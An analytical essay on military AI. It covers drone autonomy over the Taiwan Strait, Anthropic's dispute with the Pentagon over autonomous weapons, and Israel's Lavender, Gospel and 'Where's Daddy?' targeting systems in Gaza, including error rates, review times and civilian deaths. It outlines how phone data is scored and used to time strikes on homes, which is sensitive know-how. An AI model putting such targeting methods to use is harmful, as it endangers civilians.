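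The lessons of Ukraine may not transfer very well to Taiwan, though. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which is far too wide for the small drones that Ukraine makes by the million, or for drones guided by cable. Drones with enough range would spend much of their flight where the enemy could jam their radio links and satellite navigation. The military case for autonomy is therefore stronger there than in Ukraine. The moral case against it may be a little weaker, at least at sea, because a warship is easier to recognise than a truck and has fewer civilians around it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape".

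### Can a supplier set limits?

Even if governments leave room for autonomous weapons, the companies might refuse to supply them. The best test of this so far came in 2026, and Thornhill's freely available work doesn't cover it. In February the Pentagon blacklisted the American AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then made deals with other AI firms that appear to give it more control. In August a judge in San Francisco found one of the two legal designations behind the blacklisting unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

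Anthropic kept to its limits, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. The Pentagon's technology chief said that by September 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A refusal would have more force if every capable supplier joined in, but each has a reason to take the contract that another turns down.

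Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, concluded that the public should repair its democratic institutions rather than rely on one AI company being more ethical than another. Helsing also wants elected governments to make the ethical decisions. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, the elected government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did.

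## What did he ask about AI targeting in Gaza?

Thornhill's 2025 episode *Battlefield AI* is about the Israeli army's AI targeting aids. In its notes for the episode, the Financial Times asks whether AI can reduce civilian deaths and prevent breaches of the laws of war, or has only sped up the killing. The notes name his four guests but don't include an answer from Thornhill or anything the guests said. Two of the guests have set out their views elsewhere.

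Tal Mimran, the law lecturer, has represented Israel before UN human rights bodies. In an article in *JUSTICE*, a Jewish lawyers' magazine, he describes the analysts' work of identifying targets as one part of a longer process, in which legal advisers check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. He wants states to keep a human in the decision loop and to review the legality of such tools before using them.

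Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, has much less faith in the human part of the process. In an article for The Conversation, she wrote that autonomous warfare "is already here and the consequences are horrifying". She argued that Israel had automated most of the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it, and that software now found people, determined their location, tracked them and marked them as targets.

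Nadim Nashif's group, 7amleh, campaigns against the surveillance of Palestinians, and that surveillance supplies the data for this software. Hamutal Meridor ran the Israeli business of Palantir, the American company that makes the Pentagon's main targeting software, before co-founding Kela. The notes don't state either guest's position, and their jobs are a poor basis for guessing.

### From phone records to an air strike

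Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, is the most detailed public account of an AI targeting aid. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

Suppose a man in Gaza City is using a phone that once belonged to a member of Hamas. The army has data on him because its surveillance covers most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Lavender has learned from the records of known militants which characteristics they tend to share, and it scores almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how closely they match. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine in a book, where his examples of such characteristics include changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The man's phone gives him a high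 score.

Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. An officer then listens to a recording to check that the target is male, because the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women. If the target is male, a second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks his phone and sends an alert when he gets home, and an officer marks the house for bombing.

The only human check in this process can't catch a mistake about whose phone it is. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said most of Lavender's errors were of this kind. A militant would give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force would bomb that person's home.

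The Gospel does a similar job for buildings. *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (Kozlovski, 2024) says it reportedly produced 100 new targets a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that its military said the Gospel was helping it find the enemy quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

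### The army's reply

The Israeli military rejected most of the officers' account. Its full statement is in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military, in The Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | Up to 37,000 | Lavender is "simply a database", and not a list of people to attack |
| Errors | About 10%, from a manual check of several hundred names | The army has no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist |
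| Human review | About 20 seconds per junior target | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths accepted | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

Much of the reply is about what the army's rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be largely true. But they contradict each other on whether the army uses AI to predict who is a militant, and the evidence on that point favours the officers. Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The lecturer said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021.

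No such recording exists to settle how long officers spent on each name. Meyer (2024) noted in the Fortune article *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* that the magazine could not verify the officers' accounts. David Kovar, a specialist with contracts at the US Department of Defense, said in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets, but he was presumably judging from outside.

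### What a 10% error rate means

If the 10 per cent error rate in the sample held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong to an armed group.

That figure is a rough estimate of the mistakes on the list, not a death toll. The list had 37,000 names at its longest, and nobody has published how many of those people the army attacked. If the officers checked 300 names, chance alone could put the true number of mistakes between about 2,400 and 5,000.

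The changing threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that when officers ran short of targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. The evidence against those people was weaker, so the error rate was probably higher. The 3,700 mistakes amount to about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so wrongly flagging one more person in every 600 would double the number of mistakes.

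The 90% accuracy figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose label, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified operatives.

The 3,700 also leaves out everyone else in the house. If 100 strikes on homes each killed the target and three civilians, a 10% error rate would mean the deaths of 90 militants, ten men flagged by mistake and 300 other civilians. (Three is an invented figure, well below the reported limit of 15 or 20.) A perfect Lavender would have spared the ten men and the 30 people who died with them, but the other 270 civilians would still have died. Most of the civilian deaths in this example therefore come from the decision to bomb men at home with their families.

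### More discriminate, or only faster?

AI can plausibly make attacks more precise, because software can compare far more information than an analyst can and isn't motivated by revenge. B., who, like his colleagues, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

A tool can be more accurate than a person and still lead to many more deaths if it lets an army attack many more people. In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and analysts investigated each one at length. If they had investigated 50 commanders and been wrong about one in five, they would have marked ten people by mistake. Lavender would have half that error rate but make 370 times as many mistakes.

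After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing was a target at home, and it then turned to AI because it didn't have the staff to identify them all. Without AI it might have bombed fewer homes, or relied on even less information. Bombing fewer homes seems more likely, because the officers described a constant shortage of names and superiors who shouted at them for more. But one officer said he found Lavender's targets more ethical than the evacuated high-rises the army destroyed for "deterrence".

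*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, concluded that AI could refine targeting but that Israel had used it more for speed than accuracy. Its author had at first thought the software played a more limited role, but changed position after the reports on Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of Israel's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* later reported that an internal Israeli database indicated 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure is less informative about AI because it doesn't separate Lavender's targets from the rest of the war.

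On the reported evidence, the answer to the episode's question is that AI mainly sped up the killing in Gaza. It didn't have to, because a program that can detect when a man comes home to his family can also detect when he leaves, and officers could have waited until then to strike.

### What a targeting system needs

Few armies could quickly copy this. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think-tank, said in a Lawfare podcast, *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), that an army needs a deep surveillance network, algorithms trained for the place where it is fighting, a lot of computing power, software that shows a commander the evidence, and weapons that can reach the target in time. The training does not transfer well. When the Pentagon was developing Maven, the software that Palantir now supplies, models that were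 right 70% of the time in places like Afghanistan were right less than 30% of the time in the forests of the Philippines.

According to Feldstein, Israel was intercepting about a million Palestinian phone calls a day and ran out of room to store them, so it used Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft pulled out of the contract after the Guardian exposed it, which suggests that a supplier can at least inconvenience an army. Google and Amazon have had a $1.2bn cloud contract with Israel since 2021. One article that the Financial Times linked to Thornhill's episode is about staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who wanted to challenge its defence deals and links to Israel.

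Feldstein expects complete systems to spread slowly, first to rich countries with dangerous neighbours, such as the United Arab Emirates. Countries that already have them are using them more widely. Computer Says Maybe's *Israel’s AI Kill List in Lebanon w/ Nabih Bulos* discusses a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report on Israel's use of phone data to choose targets in Lebanon. In the Iran war of 2026, American forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of one every four minutes.

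### Approval in name only

Because an officer formally approves each target, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender or the Gospel. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty, finds both systems deeply concerning but accepts in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that they fall outside the definition. But if an officer needs only 20 seconds and a male voice to approve a target, Schwarz's phrase "autonomous warfare" describes the practice better than the legal category does.

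Whatever software an attacker uses, the laws of war require it to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. One officer defended the short checks by saying that in war there is no time to investigate everyone. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 100 officers a little over nine weeks. Israel's army is large enough to have found the officers, but it would have had to attack more slowly.

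Sarah O'Connor, another FT columnist, questioned human oversight more generally on 17 March 2026. The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines* reports that she doubted how much control people can have once software has cut the kill chain from hours to minutes or seconds. She wrote that "the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence". Thornhill may not share this view, but it fits the Lavender case well. An army has less reason to limit what the software may attack if it believes an officer is checking than if it knows nobody is.

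Kay Firth-Butterfield, the lawyer who wrote the Innovator article, adds that the officer may also be blamed. She uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes responsibility for a system they could hardly control. B. had dozens of names a day to think about, unlike the usual counterexample, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had one extraordinary alarm to think about and correctly judged that its warning of American missiles was false.

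Feldstein also doubts that a 70-second review is meaningful oversight. But he uses the same figure for the interval between strikes in Iran, which is different from the time spent reviewing each target. If 50 teams work in parallel, an army can strike every 70 seconds and still review each target for almost an hour. A campaign's pace therefore doesn't prove that its reviews are a formality.

RUSI published a much more favourable account of the Israeli process. It said military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day, and concluded that Israeli officers approve every strike with full knowledge. If that is right, the software does not excuse the civilian deaths, because people knowingly accepted them.

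The rate at which officers reject names would be better evidence than either the pace or the signatures. If one name in ten is wrong, an officer who checks properly should reject roughly one in ten. If officers reject almost none, their approval is a formality. An army could easily record this rate, but other governments could see it only if the army shared it.
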